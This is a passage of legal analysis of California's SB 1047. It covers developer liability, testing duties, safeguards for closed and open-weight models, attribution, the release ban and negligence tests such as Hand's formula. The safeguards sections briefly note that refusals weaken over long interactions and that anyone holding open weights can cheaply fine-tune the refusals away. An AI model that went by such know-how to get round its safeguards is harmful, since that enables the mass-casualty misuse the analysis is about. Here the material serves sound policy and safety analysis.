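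*My takes on SB 1047* gives the example of a developer that tests an open-weight model thoroughly and finds that it cannot help anyone make a bioweapon. Years later, someone discovers a new way of combining models with other software, and a criminal uses that method to make a bioweapon. According to the post, the developer would not be liable because it could not reasonably have foreseen the discovery. This is probably right for the original assessment.

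Not knowing about a danger would have been a poor excuse if others had already found it. An earlier draft treated a risk as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had identified it before release. The final text dropped that rule but still required developers to consider industry best practices, and a court could have reached much the same result by applying ordinary negligence law. The objection still mostly holds for the "other grave harms" category, where the bill gave developers no guidance on which dangers to look for.

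### Would liability have discouraged testing?

Ramakrishnan raises a different problem. The threat of lawsuits can make companies reluctant to learn about the dangers of their products. A company that tests thoroughly can use its records as evidence of care, but the same records may help a plaintiff show that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish). Lawyers know this pattern from litigation over toxic substances. Ramakrishnan considers it especially worrying for AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

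In their 2024 article, van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, treat that work as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Ramakrishnan has since argued that strict liability would be at best a partial solution, because proof that a company knew of a danger would still tend to increase the damages. SB 1047 broadly followed the first two suggestions. It required developers to test their models and keep records, and it made the quality of a developer's investigation relevant, though not conclusive, in judging reasonable care.

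The duty to test a model and record the results would have ruled out the easiest way to stay ignorant of its dangers, which is to run no tests. A developer with no test records would have been in breach of the bill even if nobody could prove what the tests would have found. But the bill let the developer choose the tests. Suppose its staff suspect that a month of work with biologists would reveal a serious danger, while a set of written questions would probably give a reassuring result. A developer afraid of creating damaging evidence would still have a reason to choose the written questions, and careful records of that easy test would have satisfied the record-keeping duty.

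Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and must empower independent people to check, before harm occurs, that they do so diligently and competently enough. SB 1047 fully met only the first condition. Its auditors would have been independent, and a good one might have noticed that a developer had avoided the harder test. But the audits were yearly and did not have to come before release, so customers could have used the model for months before anyone outside the company examined how it had been tested.

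## What safeguards were required, and could open-weight models meet the duty?

After assessing its model and recording the tests, a developer had to meet two more requirements in section 22603(b) before using or releasing the model. Paragraph (3) required the developer to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Paragraph (4) required reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harms, back to it.

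A company that ran its model on its own servers could have met both duties with existing methods. Developers of open-weight models would have found this harder, because anyone could download and alter the weights, and both duties extended to derivatives the developer did not control.

### Care rather than a guaranteed result

Paragraph (3) used the word "prevent", but the developer owed only reasonable care in choosing and installing its safeguards, so a critical harm would not by itself prove a breach. A developer that tests its filters thoroughly and fixes the weaknesses it finds has not broken paragraph (3) if a terrorist still gets through by a route that no competent tester had thought of. But a developer probably has broken it if it releases a model knowing that the filters barely work in Spanish, even if nobody ever exploits the weakness.

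The June version described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required developers to "implement reasonable safeguards" and to ensure attribution "to the extent reasonably possible". The final text added "take reasonable care" to both duties. It also kept "to the extent reasonably possible" for attribution, which made that duty the weaker of the two.

The word "appropriate" linked the safeguards to the results of the assessment. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told a member of Congress that developers had to test for catastrophic capabilities and, if they found any, take reasonable steps to mitigate them. Paragraph (3) does not include that condition, but a model that cannot help anyone cause a critical harm has little need for safeguards against one.

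### Safeguards for a closed model

The bill did not list particular safeguards. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the weights, so the developer can put several layers of protection between the user and the model.

The first layer is usually refusal training, which adjusts the model itself so that it declines dangerous requests. The model has to judge a request mostly from the text it is given, so it often cannot tell a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one. Ramakrishnan also notes that trained refusals may weaken as an interaction goes on.

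Filters are separate programs that check a model's requests and answers. A developer can update them without retraining the model, but a strict filter blocks legitimate requests from biologists and a loose one lets dangerous answers through. A developer can also redirect requests instead of blocking them. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it sent queries on some sensitive topics to an older, less capable model.

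With account monitoring, a developer looks for patterns across many requests. Forty questions about laboratory equipment may each look harmless but together form a plan for a weapon. Monitoring can reveal the plan, though perhaps only after the model has answered most of the questions, and it requires the developer to examine what its customers are doing.

Staged access limits who can use a model at first. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic gave one powerful model to selected organisations, including some responsible for critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. OpenAI has asked people to verify their identity before using its models for high-risk cybersecurity work. Vetting takes time and excludes some honest users, and a person who passes it can still misuse the model.

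Ramakrishnan judges these protections "decidedly imperfect" but substantial. He cites, among other evidence, a December 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute found weaknesses in every system it examined, although defeating the best-protected models took longer and required more sophisticated attacks. Reasonable care could not have required an unbreakable safeguard, since nobody had one. A court would more likely have asked whether the developer combined several layers of protection and responded when one failed. The developer of a closed model can respond by suspending an account, changing a filter or withdrawing the model.

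### Tracing harm back to a model

Paragraph (4) referred to a model's "actions" and to critical harms "resulting from their actions". This language suits an AI agent, meaning a model that operates software by itself, better than a chatbot that answers chemistry questions. A court could have treated an answer as an action. But unlike the safeguard duty, the paragraph did not mention "materially enabling" a harm, so a developer could have argued that it had no duty to make a model's advice traceable.

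An early draft required developers to make actions traceable to the model and to "any user responsible". The Assembly committee removed the reference to users in June 2024. The final text required developers to be able to trace an attack to their model, but not to the person behind it.

The bill left the method open. Suppose an attack shuts down a water plant, and investigators recover the commands that did it. Three kinds of evidence might connect those commands to a model:

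- **Logs.** The developer's records might show its model issuing the same commands at the same times. But they cover only activity on the developer's own servers, and keeping detailed records of what customers do has a cost in privacy.
- **Watermarks.** A developer can build a faint statistical pattern into a model's choice of words, which a detector can later look for. The pattern is hard to find in short texts and may not survive editing. It would be of little use at the water plant, because a command usually has to take one exact form.
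- **Agent identifiers.** An agent can present a label to the websites and services it uses, much as a car carries a number plate. This works only if those services check for the label and the person running the agent leaves it in place.

Zvi, who supported SB 1047, stressed that it did not require perfect attribution. He contrasted it with AB 3211, another 2024 California bill, which he said required 99% reliable watermarks.

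Someone who downloads a model's weights decides what to log and whether to use watermarks or identifiers. The developer could still keep an exact copy of every version it published, so that investigators could compare the copy's behaviour with a suspect system's. It might have been able to do little else, but the duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible", which would probably have excused it from doing more. The attribution duty alone is therefore unlikely to have prevented an open release.

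### Who was responsible for altered copies?

Several of the bill's duties, including those on shutdown and incident reporting, covered only derivatives "controlled by" the developer. The safeguard duty, the attribution duty and the release ban had no such limit. Courts usually treat a difference like this as deliberate. These provisions could therefore have covered an altered copy on a stranger's computer, which the developer could not see or switch off.

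The safeguard duty was less harsh than it sounds because it applied before release. The developer had to take reasonable care at that stage, given what other people were likely to do with the model, but did not have to monitor every copy for years afterwards.

The table shows who would have had the duties in subdivision (b) under the thresholds that applied until 2027.

| What someone did with a covered model | Status in the final text | Who had the duties |
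|---|---|---|
| Copied it without changes | Derivative | Original developer |
| Added tools or other software, without fine-tuning | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tuned it for $10 million or less | Not listed as a fine-tuned derivative | Unclear, but probably the original developer |
| Fine-tuned it for more than $10 million, with less than 3 × 10^25 operations | Derivative | Original developer |
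| Fine-tuned it for more than $10 million, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | New covered model | The company that fine-tuned it |

The third row matters most for open-weight models, because removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million. Because of the apparent drafting mistake in the August amendments, the final text, read literally, left out the copies that open-weight developers were most worried about.

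If a developer had argued that it had no duty to protect against those copies, the Attorney General would have had two good answers. First, the bill still covered the original model and every unmodified download of it, and the developer had to take reasonable care that they did not "materially enable" a critical harm. If a criminal spends $2,000 on fine-tuning and uses the result in an attack, nearly all of the model's ability still comes from the original training. Second, the safety protocol had to describe how the developer tested for risks from post-training modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size. A separate clause on combinations might also have covered a fine-tuned copy combined with other software.

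The first answer is awkward because if an original model can materially enable harm through a cheap fine-tune, it can presumably do so through an expensive one too. Yet the legislature meant responsibility for an expensive fine-tune to pass to the company that paid for it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported Wiener's promise that open-source developers would not be liable for models that others had substantially fine-tuned. A court could have treated the two cases differently because the bill named a new developer only for the expensive fine-tune. It would probably have left the original developer responsible for cheaply fine-tuned copies, but the bill's wording gave that developer a real defence.

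The fine-tuning threshold was nearly a third of the computing power used to train the smallest covered model, so the original developer had to answer for its model's safety even after extensive retraining by others. The Assembly committee said it was "not clear that this is possible". It compared a leaked and possibly unreliable figure for GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), with OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples could begin to change a model's behaviour. Those examples amount to roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of the training data. The comparison shows how little fine-tuning it might take to change a model's behaviour, though such a change is not necessarily dangerous.

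### The dispute in 2024

Opponents argued that developers could not promise how strangers would use a published model. In a letter of 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open AI development, compared a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot give an assurance that no criminal will use it to write a ransom note. They added that developers could not control their users without seriously harming rights such as privacy. They objected in particular to having to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives.

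The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill favoured closed models and contained no specific protections for open ones. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Fortune (2024) listed the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the bill's critics, and reported that opponents thought it made developers fear liability for models that customers had modified. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* described a wider fear that Meta would stop publishing weights and that startups unable to train their own models would suffer. The strongest version of the objection was that the bill amounted to a ban on open models, because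 anyone can fine-tune one to do harm.

Some of these complaints concerned wording that the legislature later changed. The Mozilla letter came a week before the August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the bill placed its safety duties on the original developer unless the fine-tuning was very large.

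The firm's objection to the shutdown requirement had a better basis in the text. The bill at that point limited the requirement to derivatives under the developer's control but had no similar limit for covered models. Wiener replied that a developer would not have to be able to shut down a model once it had been open-sourced. The final text settled the matter by adding "controlled by a developer" to the clause on covered models.

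Supporters made two main arguments about safeguards. The first was that reasonable care requires only what is feasible. Zvi wrote that a developer does not have to make an unreasonable effort. The second was that a developer is not responsible for harm that a criminal could have caused just as well without its model. Zvi argued that if the bill still restricted open models more than closed ones, that would be because open models were more dangerous.

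### Could an open-weight developer have complied?

The feasibility argument is correct that no developer would have broken the safeguard duty merely because nobody had invented a way to make refusals survive fine-tuning. But keeping the weights private is a feasible precaution for every developer, so a court could still have asked whether publishing them was careless.

A developer could have replied that a safeguard is something added to a model, and that subdivision (c) governs the decision whether to release it. This is a reasonable reading of paragraph (3), since otherwise the two provisions would overlap heavily. But it would not have helped the developer of a dangerous model much, because the ban on release applied however careful the developer had been. Zvi accepted this consequence. He thought a developer that could not take reasonable care and still publish its model should solve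 that problem before going ahead.

The argument about added risk helps open developers more, but Zvi stated it too broadly. Because the bill had an exclusion for public information, a model that only repeated textbook biology would have been safe to publish. The exclusion did not cover answers available only from a rival's covered model.

The most important factor was therefore what the model could do after someone had removed its safeguards. If even the altered model added little to a criminal's abilities, the developer could have published it with modest precautions. Publication would probably have been unlawful if only refusals and filters made the risk acceptable. The bill did not ban open-weight models as such, but it would have limited how dangerous they could be. That limit could eventually have kept companies that publish their most capable models from continuing to do so.

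Later evidence has strengthened the case for assessing an open model with its safeguards removed. Writing in 2026, Ramakrishnan reports that research on more robust safeguards for open models has not yet succeeded and may never succeed. Anyone with the weights and modest technical skill can remove the protections. People may also discover new ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release, when the developer can no longer correct or recall the copies. During the debate over the bill, House Science Committee Democrats had written in letters that AI safety was an unsolved technical challenge and that the available standards and evaluations were underdeveloped. They saw this as a reason not to pass such a restrictive law, but it is equally a reason for caution about releases that nobody can reverse.

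An open-weight developer could still have taken useful precautions before publication. It could have left material on dangerous biology out of the training data, so that others could draw less of that knowledge out of the model later. It could have fine-tuned a private copy to find out what others might achieve by doing the same, or offered the model through its own servers for several months and watched how people tried to misuse it. It could also have given the weights to a few trusted researchers and kept the public on a monitored service, though a leak would have ended that arrangement. A licence forbidding misuse would have done little to stop a terrorist, and section 22606(c) would have voided any term that shifted the developer's liability under the bill to people who downloaded the model.

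Research would have suffered if developers had kept more weights private. Ramakrishnan points out that studying how a model works internally often requires full access to its weights, and that open release lets people outside the largest companies do safety research. A developer could have cited these benefits to justify a release whose risks were uncertain, but they would have done little to justify one when there was strong evidence that the model could help cause mass casualties.

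The timing of an open release could also have affected what care required. Ramakrishnan notes that companies with the most capable models usually keep them closed. A developer releasing a less advanced open model could have learned from how criminals had tried to misuse closed models of similar ability, and defenders would have had time to fix some of the weaknesses those models exposed. The closer an open model was to the frontier, the less of this experience its developer would have had. Even a long record of safe use on monitored servers could not have shown how people would use a model without monitoring.

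## What would have made a risk "unreasonable" and barred release?

Section 22603(c) prohibited a developer from using or releasing a covered model or derivative "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". The bill did not define an unreasonable risk, and it set no probability, number of deaths or test score above which a developer had to hold a model back. The ban does not use the words "reasonable care", which appear in the duties on safeguards and tracing.

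SB 1047 allowed the release of a model that carried some risk, as long as the risk was not unreasonable. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a letter from the bill's opponents, asked whether going ahead could ever be reasonable if a developer could not totally eliminate the possibility that a third party would use its model to cause a critical harm. Under this standard, it could. Negligence law takes the same approach. In a case about an injured child, the Supreme Court of California wrote that a landowner has no duty to prevent every possibility of harm.

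A small wording change in the summer of 2024 also narrowed the ban. The June version from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The final text replaced "can" with "will". A model may be able to cause harm but never do so, because its safeguards hold or because nobody who wants to do harm gets access to it. The new wording shifted the focus from the model's abilities to the chance that a critical harm would actually happen, though it did not require certainty.

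### Would a careful developer have been safe?

Suppose a developer spends months testing a model with skilled biologists, finds nothing alarming and releases it. A year later, someone discovers that an unusual style of prompting gets the model to guide novices through making a dangerous virus. The model already had this ability when it was released, but no tester had thought of that style. Did the developer break the law by releasing it?

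If a developer had released a model with an unreasonable risk that a careful company could not have found, whether it broke the law would have depended on how the release bar was read. On a fault reading, the developer would not have violated the bar, which would have covered only risks it knew about or should have known about. On an objective reading, the developer would have broken the law because the risk existed.

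Under either reading, a developer that knew the remaining risk was unreasonable could not have released the model, however good its safeguards were.

Supporters of the bill generally described unreasonable risk in terms of fault. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines it as a risk "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", and a reasonable person can judge only from what they know or could find out. Zvi wrote that the standard had become reasonable care and that developers did not have to fully prevent all harms. Calvin said the change to reasonable care applied "throughout the bill".

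The idea of risk also supports the fault reading. In hindsight, a catastrophe either happened or did not, so a probability such as 1% makes sense only in relation to some body of information. The most natural choice is what the developer could have known when it decided to release the model. Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case, *Lance v. Wyeth*, that took this approach, holding that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

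The bill's text, however, mostly favours the objective reading. The legislature wrote "reasonable care" into several neighbouring duties but not into the ban on release. The August amendments do not explain the omission, because the phrase they replaced, "reasonable assurance", had never appeared in that ban.

The testing rules also suggest that an unreasonable risk was a fact about the model, which even a good test might fail to detect. The safety protocol had to identify a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether a model posed an unreasonable risk. If a risk were unreasonable only when a careful developer would have noticed it, a careful evaluation could never miss one, and that wording would make less sense.

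The whistleblower protections similarly separate the danger of a model from the conduct of the company. Employees could have reported a model that posed an unreasonable risk "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". This is weaker evidence, though, because the protections would also have covered models too small to fall under the rest of the bill.

Section 22606(b), which lists factors for judging care, supports either reading. It applies when a court decides whether a developer exercised reasonable care "as required in Section 22603". A developer could have argued that this phrase covers all of Section 22603, including the release bar. Taken more literally, the factors apply only to the duties that require reasonable care, and the release bar does not require it. The bill also required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which would have helped the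 Attorney General.

The objective reading resembles strict liability but would have been less severe. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues for strict liability by comparing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where even careful people have to pay for the injuries that result. Under the objective reading, the Attorney General would still have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable at the time of release, so an injury alone would not have put a developer in breach. A developer that released a model with large benefits and a tiny risk would not have violated the ban on either reading, even if the harm occurred.

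A court would probably have accepted that taking care was no defence to the release bar, but judged the risk from information that people in the field could have obtained at the time. In the virus example, the developer would have been in breach if evaluators elsewhere already knew the prompting style, even if its own staff had worked diligently and missed it, but not if the style was a real discovery. This compromise is consistent with the omission of the missing words from subdivision (c), and it doesn't hold a developer responsible for facts that nobody could have known.

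The choice between the readings would have mattered less once the danger was discovered. The ban continued to apply after release, so under either reading the developer would then have had to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The dispute would mainly have concerned penalties and damages for the time before the discovery.

### Likelihood, severity and the cost of precautions

A court would still have needed a way to tell reasonable risks from unreasonable ones. Judges in negligence cases usually consider how likely and severe the harm was and how burdensome further precautions would have been. Fathom describes a hypothetical AI lawsuit in which the injured person argues that the harm was severe and very likely, and the developer replies that the precautions were too burdensome or not feasible.

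The best-known version of this test comes from Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a decision of a federal appeals court in New York. The case concerned a barge, the *Anna C*, that sank in January 1944 after breaking loose from its moorings. One question was whether its owner should have kept an attendant on board. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand gave each of the three considerations a letter:

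- *P* is the probability that the harm will happen.
- *L* is the loss if it does.
- *B* is the burden of adequate precautions.

A person who fails to take a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, meaning that the burden of the precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of harm without it (*P*) times the size of the loss (*L*). These values depend on the circumstances. Hand noted that a barge is more dangerous when a storm threatens or in a crowded harbour where people are constantly moving other barges. The burden of keeping an attendant aboard included more than wages, because the attendant had to be able to go ashore sometimes.

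Few precautions remove a risk completely. If a precaution only makes the harm less likely, the fair comparison is between its cost and the resulting reduction in expected loss.

California courts use the ideas behind the formula more than the formula itself. Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, a law firm's copy of the state's standard jury instruction, contains no formula. Jurors must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The instruction for accidents on someone's property, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1001. Basic Duty of Care* (2025), is more detailed. It lets jurors consider, among other things, the property's location and how likely someone was to enter it in the way the injured person did.

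Severity matters in California too. The Supreme Court of California has held that a business must take care in proportion to its dangers, and Justia's *Negligence*, a list of the state's jury instructions, includes separate ones for dangerous situations and for transmitting electric power. Judges also consider the cost of precautions when deciding whether someone owed a duty at all. The factors listed in the California Court of Appeal's *Munoz v. Davis* (1983) include the usefulness of the activity compared with its risks, and each side's ability to take practical steps to prevent injury.

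A California court would therefore probably have used Hand's formula to organise the evidence, without expecting a calculation to settle the case.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer's model has a 1% chance each year of enabling a critical harm. A new safeguard costs $20 million a year and would cut that chance to 0.2%. The table compares a harm at the bill's minimum of $500 million with one a hundred times larger.

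| | Loss of $500 million | Loss of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without the safeguard (1%) | $5 million | $500 million |
| Expected yearly loss with the safeguard (0.2%) | $1 million | $100 million |
| Yearly saving in expected loss | $4 million | $400 million |
| Yearly cost of the safeguard | $20 million | $20 million |
| Does Hand's formula require the safeguard? | No | Yes |

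The safeguard works equally well in both columns, but it is worth its cost only when the possible loss exceeds $2.5 billion, because 0.8% of that is $20 million. Most of the bill's critical harms could also involve mass casualties, so anyone using the formula would have to put a dollar value on deaths, which a jury might refuse to do.

*L* includes everyone's losses, even those the developer could never pay for. Ramakrishnan gives an example of a company worth $5 billion that could contribute to a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three safety programmes:

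- a basic one for $10 million, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%;
- an advanced one for $50 million, which lowers it to 0.5%;
- a comprehensive one for $200 million, which lowers it to 0.1%.

On these figures, moving from the advanced programme to the comprehensive one costs another $150 million and reduces the expected loss by $800 million, so Hand's formula requires the move. The company can't lose more than the $5 billion it has. If it considered only its own money, and expected to lose everything in a catastrophe whatever precautions it took, it would choose the basic programme. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives the company a reason to spend more, because a court might excuse it if it had taken good care.

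Even the comprehensive programme leaves an expected loss of $200 million. In the earlier example, the developer facing a $50 billion loss still has an expected loss of $100 million a year after installing its safeguard. Under the formula, the developer should buy the safeguard, but the formula does not determine whether the developer may then release the model.

### Whether to release at all

The safeguard question concerns how carefully to do something, which economists call the level of care. The release question concerns whether to do it, which they call the level of activity. Ramakrishnan illustrates the distinction with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk for little benefit, but few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing that route. If the driver is careful on the road, courts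 in negligence cases usually do not consider whether the trip was worth making.

Some legal scholars think negligence has the same gap for AI. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that a court cannot find a developer negligent if its model behaves dangerously in a way that current science cannot predict or prevent, because there was no precaution the developer should have taken. Strict liability would cover this case. Elsewhere, discussing his proposal, Weil wrote that the key issue under the usual test would be whether advanced AI creates a highly significant risk "even when reasonable care is exercised".

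Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless. Courts have judged such decisions before, including in the Pennsylvania drug case and *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 British case about a cricket ball that hit someone outside the ground. In *Bolton*, Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that judges sometimes refuse to consider whether a whole activity was negligent, because they feel unqualified or society accepts the activity. But he doubts that they would excuse the release of a dangerous AI system for either reason.

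SB 1047 would have settled this dispute for covered models. It would have barred release if the remaining risk was unreasonable, so a court could not have declined to consider that risk just because the developer had been careful in other ways.

Hand's reasoning can extend to the release decision if we treat withholding the model as a precaution. The burden is then everything people would lose by not having the model released. In the invented example, suppose release is worth $1 billion a year to the developer, its customers and the public. That is ten times the remaining expected loss of $100 million, so the comparison favours release. If release were worth only $30 million, the comparison would favour withholding the model.

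The developer usually has more choices than releasing the model or abandoning it. It could delay for six months, offer the model only to vetted customers or leave out one dangerous feature. If one of these options kept $950 million of the $1 billion in benefits and removed most of the risk, the full release would be hard to defend even though its total benefits exceeded its expected harm, because it would add most of the risk for only $50 million in extra benefits.

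Averages also hide how large a disaster people are risking. Here, a one in 500 chance each year of a $50 billion disaster becomes an expected loss of $100 million a year, which sounds like an ordinary business cost. Over ten years, the chance of the disaster would be about 2%. Lord Reid's approach suggests that a judge should instead ask whether the risk is substantial and, if it is, forbid the activity regardless of profit.

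The bill leaves room for both approaches. Its opening findings refer to recognising the benefits of AI while "avoiding the most severe risks", which could support a limit that no profit could justify exceeding. But the Assembly committee described the June version as prohibiting use only in extreme cases, which suggests legislators did not expect the bar to stop many releases. A court would probably have weighed benefits against risks, but it would have been much less willing to accept commercial gains as a justification when the possible harm was mass death. It might have allowed the release in the example if the public benefits were large and no safer option was available, but the $100 million figure alone does not determine the answer.

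### Did public benefits count?

Judging whether a risk is "unreasonable" normally means weighing it against benefits. Ramakrishnan cites the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a standard summary of American tort law, under which a risk is unreasonable if its magnitude outweighs what the law regards as the social utility of the conduct. The bill's findings, which AGORA reproduces, name medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science among the benefits of AI, and a court would probably have counted benefits like these. Because the release bar mentions only risk, however, a strict reader could argue that the legislature wanted developers to ignore the benefits.

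This matters because AI developers do not receive most of the benefits they create. If a model helps a doctor find the right diagnosis, the patient gains far more than the developer earns from the question. Ramakrishnan considers this a major reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. A company that has to pay for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may withhold useful features. In an ordinary lawsuit, a California judge can protect a useful activity by ruling that the defendant owed no duty. Judges would not have had that option under SB 1047, because the bill itself created the duty, so the natural place to consider public benefits was in deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable".

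Under the release bar, the benefits used to justify a release would have had to come from the particular model and from releasing it in that particular way, not from AI in general. Ramakrishnan warns against asking too generally whether AI is worth releasing, since advanced medical models may be worth releasing even if fully autonomous agents are not. Suppose a model is excellent at both writing software and designing viruses. Programmers do not need its knowledge of viruses, so its usefulness for coding does little to justify giving everyone access to all of that knowledge. Vaccine researchers may need it, but the developer could give them access separately.

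The hardest cases involve abilities that can both cause and prevent harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help criminals break into a power company, and it can help the company repair the flaws first. Ramakrishnan argues that publishing such a model might sometimes help defenders more than attackers, especially once many similar models exist. Under the release ban, the developer would still have had to count the attacks the model enabled. The developer could have argued that the risk was reasonable because the model would prevent more attacks than it enabled, but would have needed evidence that defenders could repair their systems quickly enough.

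### Did rivals' equally risky models matter?

If another company already offers a model with the same dangerous abilities, a developer might argue that releasing its own model adds no risk, because criminals would use the other one.

The strength of this argument depends on whether criminals can use the rival's model. If its weights are free to download and anyone can remove its refusals, one more model of equal ability may add very little risk. But if the rival keeps its model on its own servers and blocks nearly all dangerous requests, that model does not make an unprotected release any safer. The developer would have had to compare what criminals could get from each model, given its safeguards.

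For harms caused by information, the bill did not count answers from other covered models as public information. This limited the argument that a second model's release added little to the risk from the first. A court could still have considered that argument when deciding whether the risk was unreasonable, but the bill's rule suggests that it should have done so cautiously.

Several equally dangerous models may create more total risk than one, because a criminal whom one company blocks can try the next, and can do whatever the weakest safeguards allow. A court that accepted the argument completely would have rewarded companies for releasing dangerous models together.

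The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, also argued that it would let other countries dominate AI and would hamper companies building technology to protect against dangerous models from elsewhere. The second argument concerns benefits, and a developer could have used it if its model did strengthen defences. The first is a reason for a legislature to reject the bill, but it would have been much less useful in court, where the issue would have been the risk of a particular model rather than the competitive position of the United States.

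### What if nobody can estimate the probability?

Hand's formula needs a value for *P*, and developers usually have no reliable one. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier journeys, but no comparable record exists for AI models and mass-casualty weapons. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, the expected yearly loss is $500 million by the first estimate and $500,000 by the second.

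The formula can still help with some decisions, such as whether to add a particular safeguard. For a possible loss of $50 billion, a $20 million safeguard is worth buying if it reduces the yearly chance of disaster by at least 1 in 2,500. Experts who cannot agree on the exact risk may agree that the safeguard reduces it by at least that much. The formula is less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because that decision requires an estimate of all the remaining risk, including dangers that nobody has identified.

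In 1983, California's highest court held that a harm can be foreseeable even if it will probably not happen, provided that a reasonably prudent person would take it into account. The case, summarised in LexPlug's *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph Co*, concerned a man who could not get out of a telephone booth before a car hit it. The booth stood 15 feet from a busy road, and there had been a similar accident before. Under the court's standard, a developer could not have dismissed a catastrophe merely because it was unlikely. But the telephone company had a warning from the earlier accident, and an AI developer might not have one.

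Uncertainty alone would probably not have barred release. An early draft required developers to rule out hazardous capabilities, but the final text did not, and the Attorney General would have had to show that an unreasonable risk existed. A developer that did not know the risk because it had avoided testing would have been in a worse position, since a court could have given outside researchers' reports more weight than the developer's lack of knowledge.

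In its 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if AI capabilities advanced suddenly. A developer that did not know how risky its model was could have given access in stages to improve its estimate before more people could use the model. Publishing the weights with the same uncertainty would have been much harder to justify.

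## How would a court have judged whether a developer took reasonable care?

Section 22606(b) of SB 1047 listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

1. the quality of its safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully it had implemented and followed that protocol;
3. whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
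4. how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

In the final text, which AGORA reproduces, all four are "relevant but not conclusive". A court would have had to consider each of them, but none could have settled the case alone. Nothing in the text limits a court to these four, so it could also have considered other factors relevant to negligence, such as the cost of a further precaution.

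Suppose a developer's protocol requires a month of testing by outside biologists, but the developer cuts this to four days to catch up with a rival's new model. Even if the protocol is the best in the industry, a court could find the developer careless because it did not follow the protocol and its investigation was superficial. A company with a short, plain protocol might have taken reasonable care if its staff had investigated the risks thoroughly.

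Following a protocol exactly would not have been a complete defence either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that people overlooked serious safety problems while complying with formal procedures. The fourth consideration would have let a court examine the quality of a developer's investigation as well as whether it had completed its checklists.

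The second consideration could have encouraged developers to promise very little, since a vague protocol is easy to follow. To counter this, the bill also made the protocol's quality a consideration and required developers to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check compliance. Section 22603(a)(4) separately required the developer to ensure that its staff implemented the protocol as written, so departing from it could itself have been a violation. A developer with a good reason to depart from the protocol would have been wise to amend it first.

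### Best practices and official guidance

Section 22603(i) required developers to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), California's Government Operations Agency and other reputable standard-setting organisations. A developer could have rejected a recommendation, but would have needed to show that it had considered the recommendation and had a reason for rejecting it.

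The state agency would have had to publish guidance by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The guidance could have included "more specific components of, or requirements under" the duties in section 22603. It is unclear whether developers would have had to follow it. The bill calls the agency's rules for auditors "binding" but does not use that word for the guidance, so a court would probably have treated the guidance as strong evidence of what reasonable care required.

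Existing guidance would have left developers to decide a lot for themselves. Choi notes that NIST's framework for managing AI risks lists broad principles, such as safety and fairness, but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to human judgement. NIST also acknowledges in the framework that there is no consensus on reliable ways to measure risk. A developer could have read the whole framework and still not known whether its biology tests were good enough.

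### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The August 2024 amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Financial auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high, though not absolute, level of confidence. A developer might test its model carefully and find that its experts still disagree about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. It is hard to see how that developer could have given reasonable assurance, but under the amended wording it could have argued that its safety protocol met the standard.

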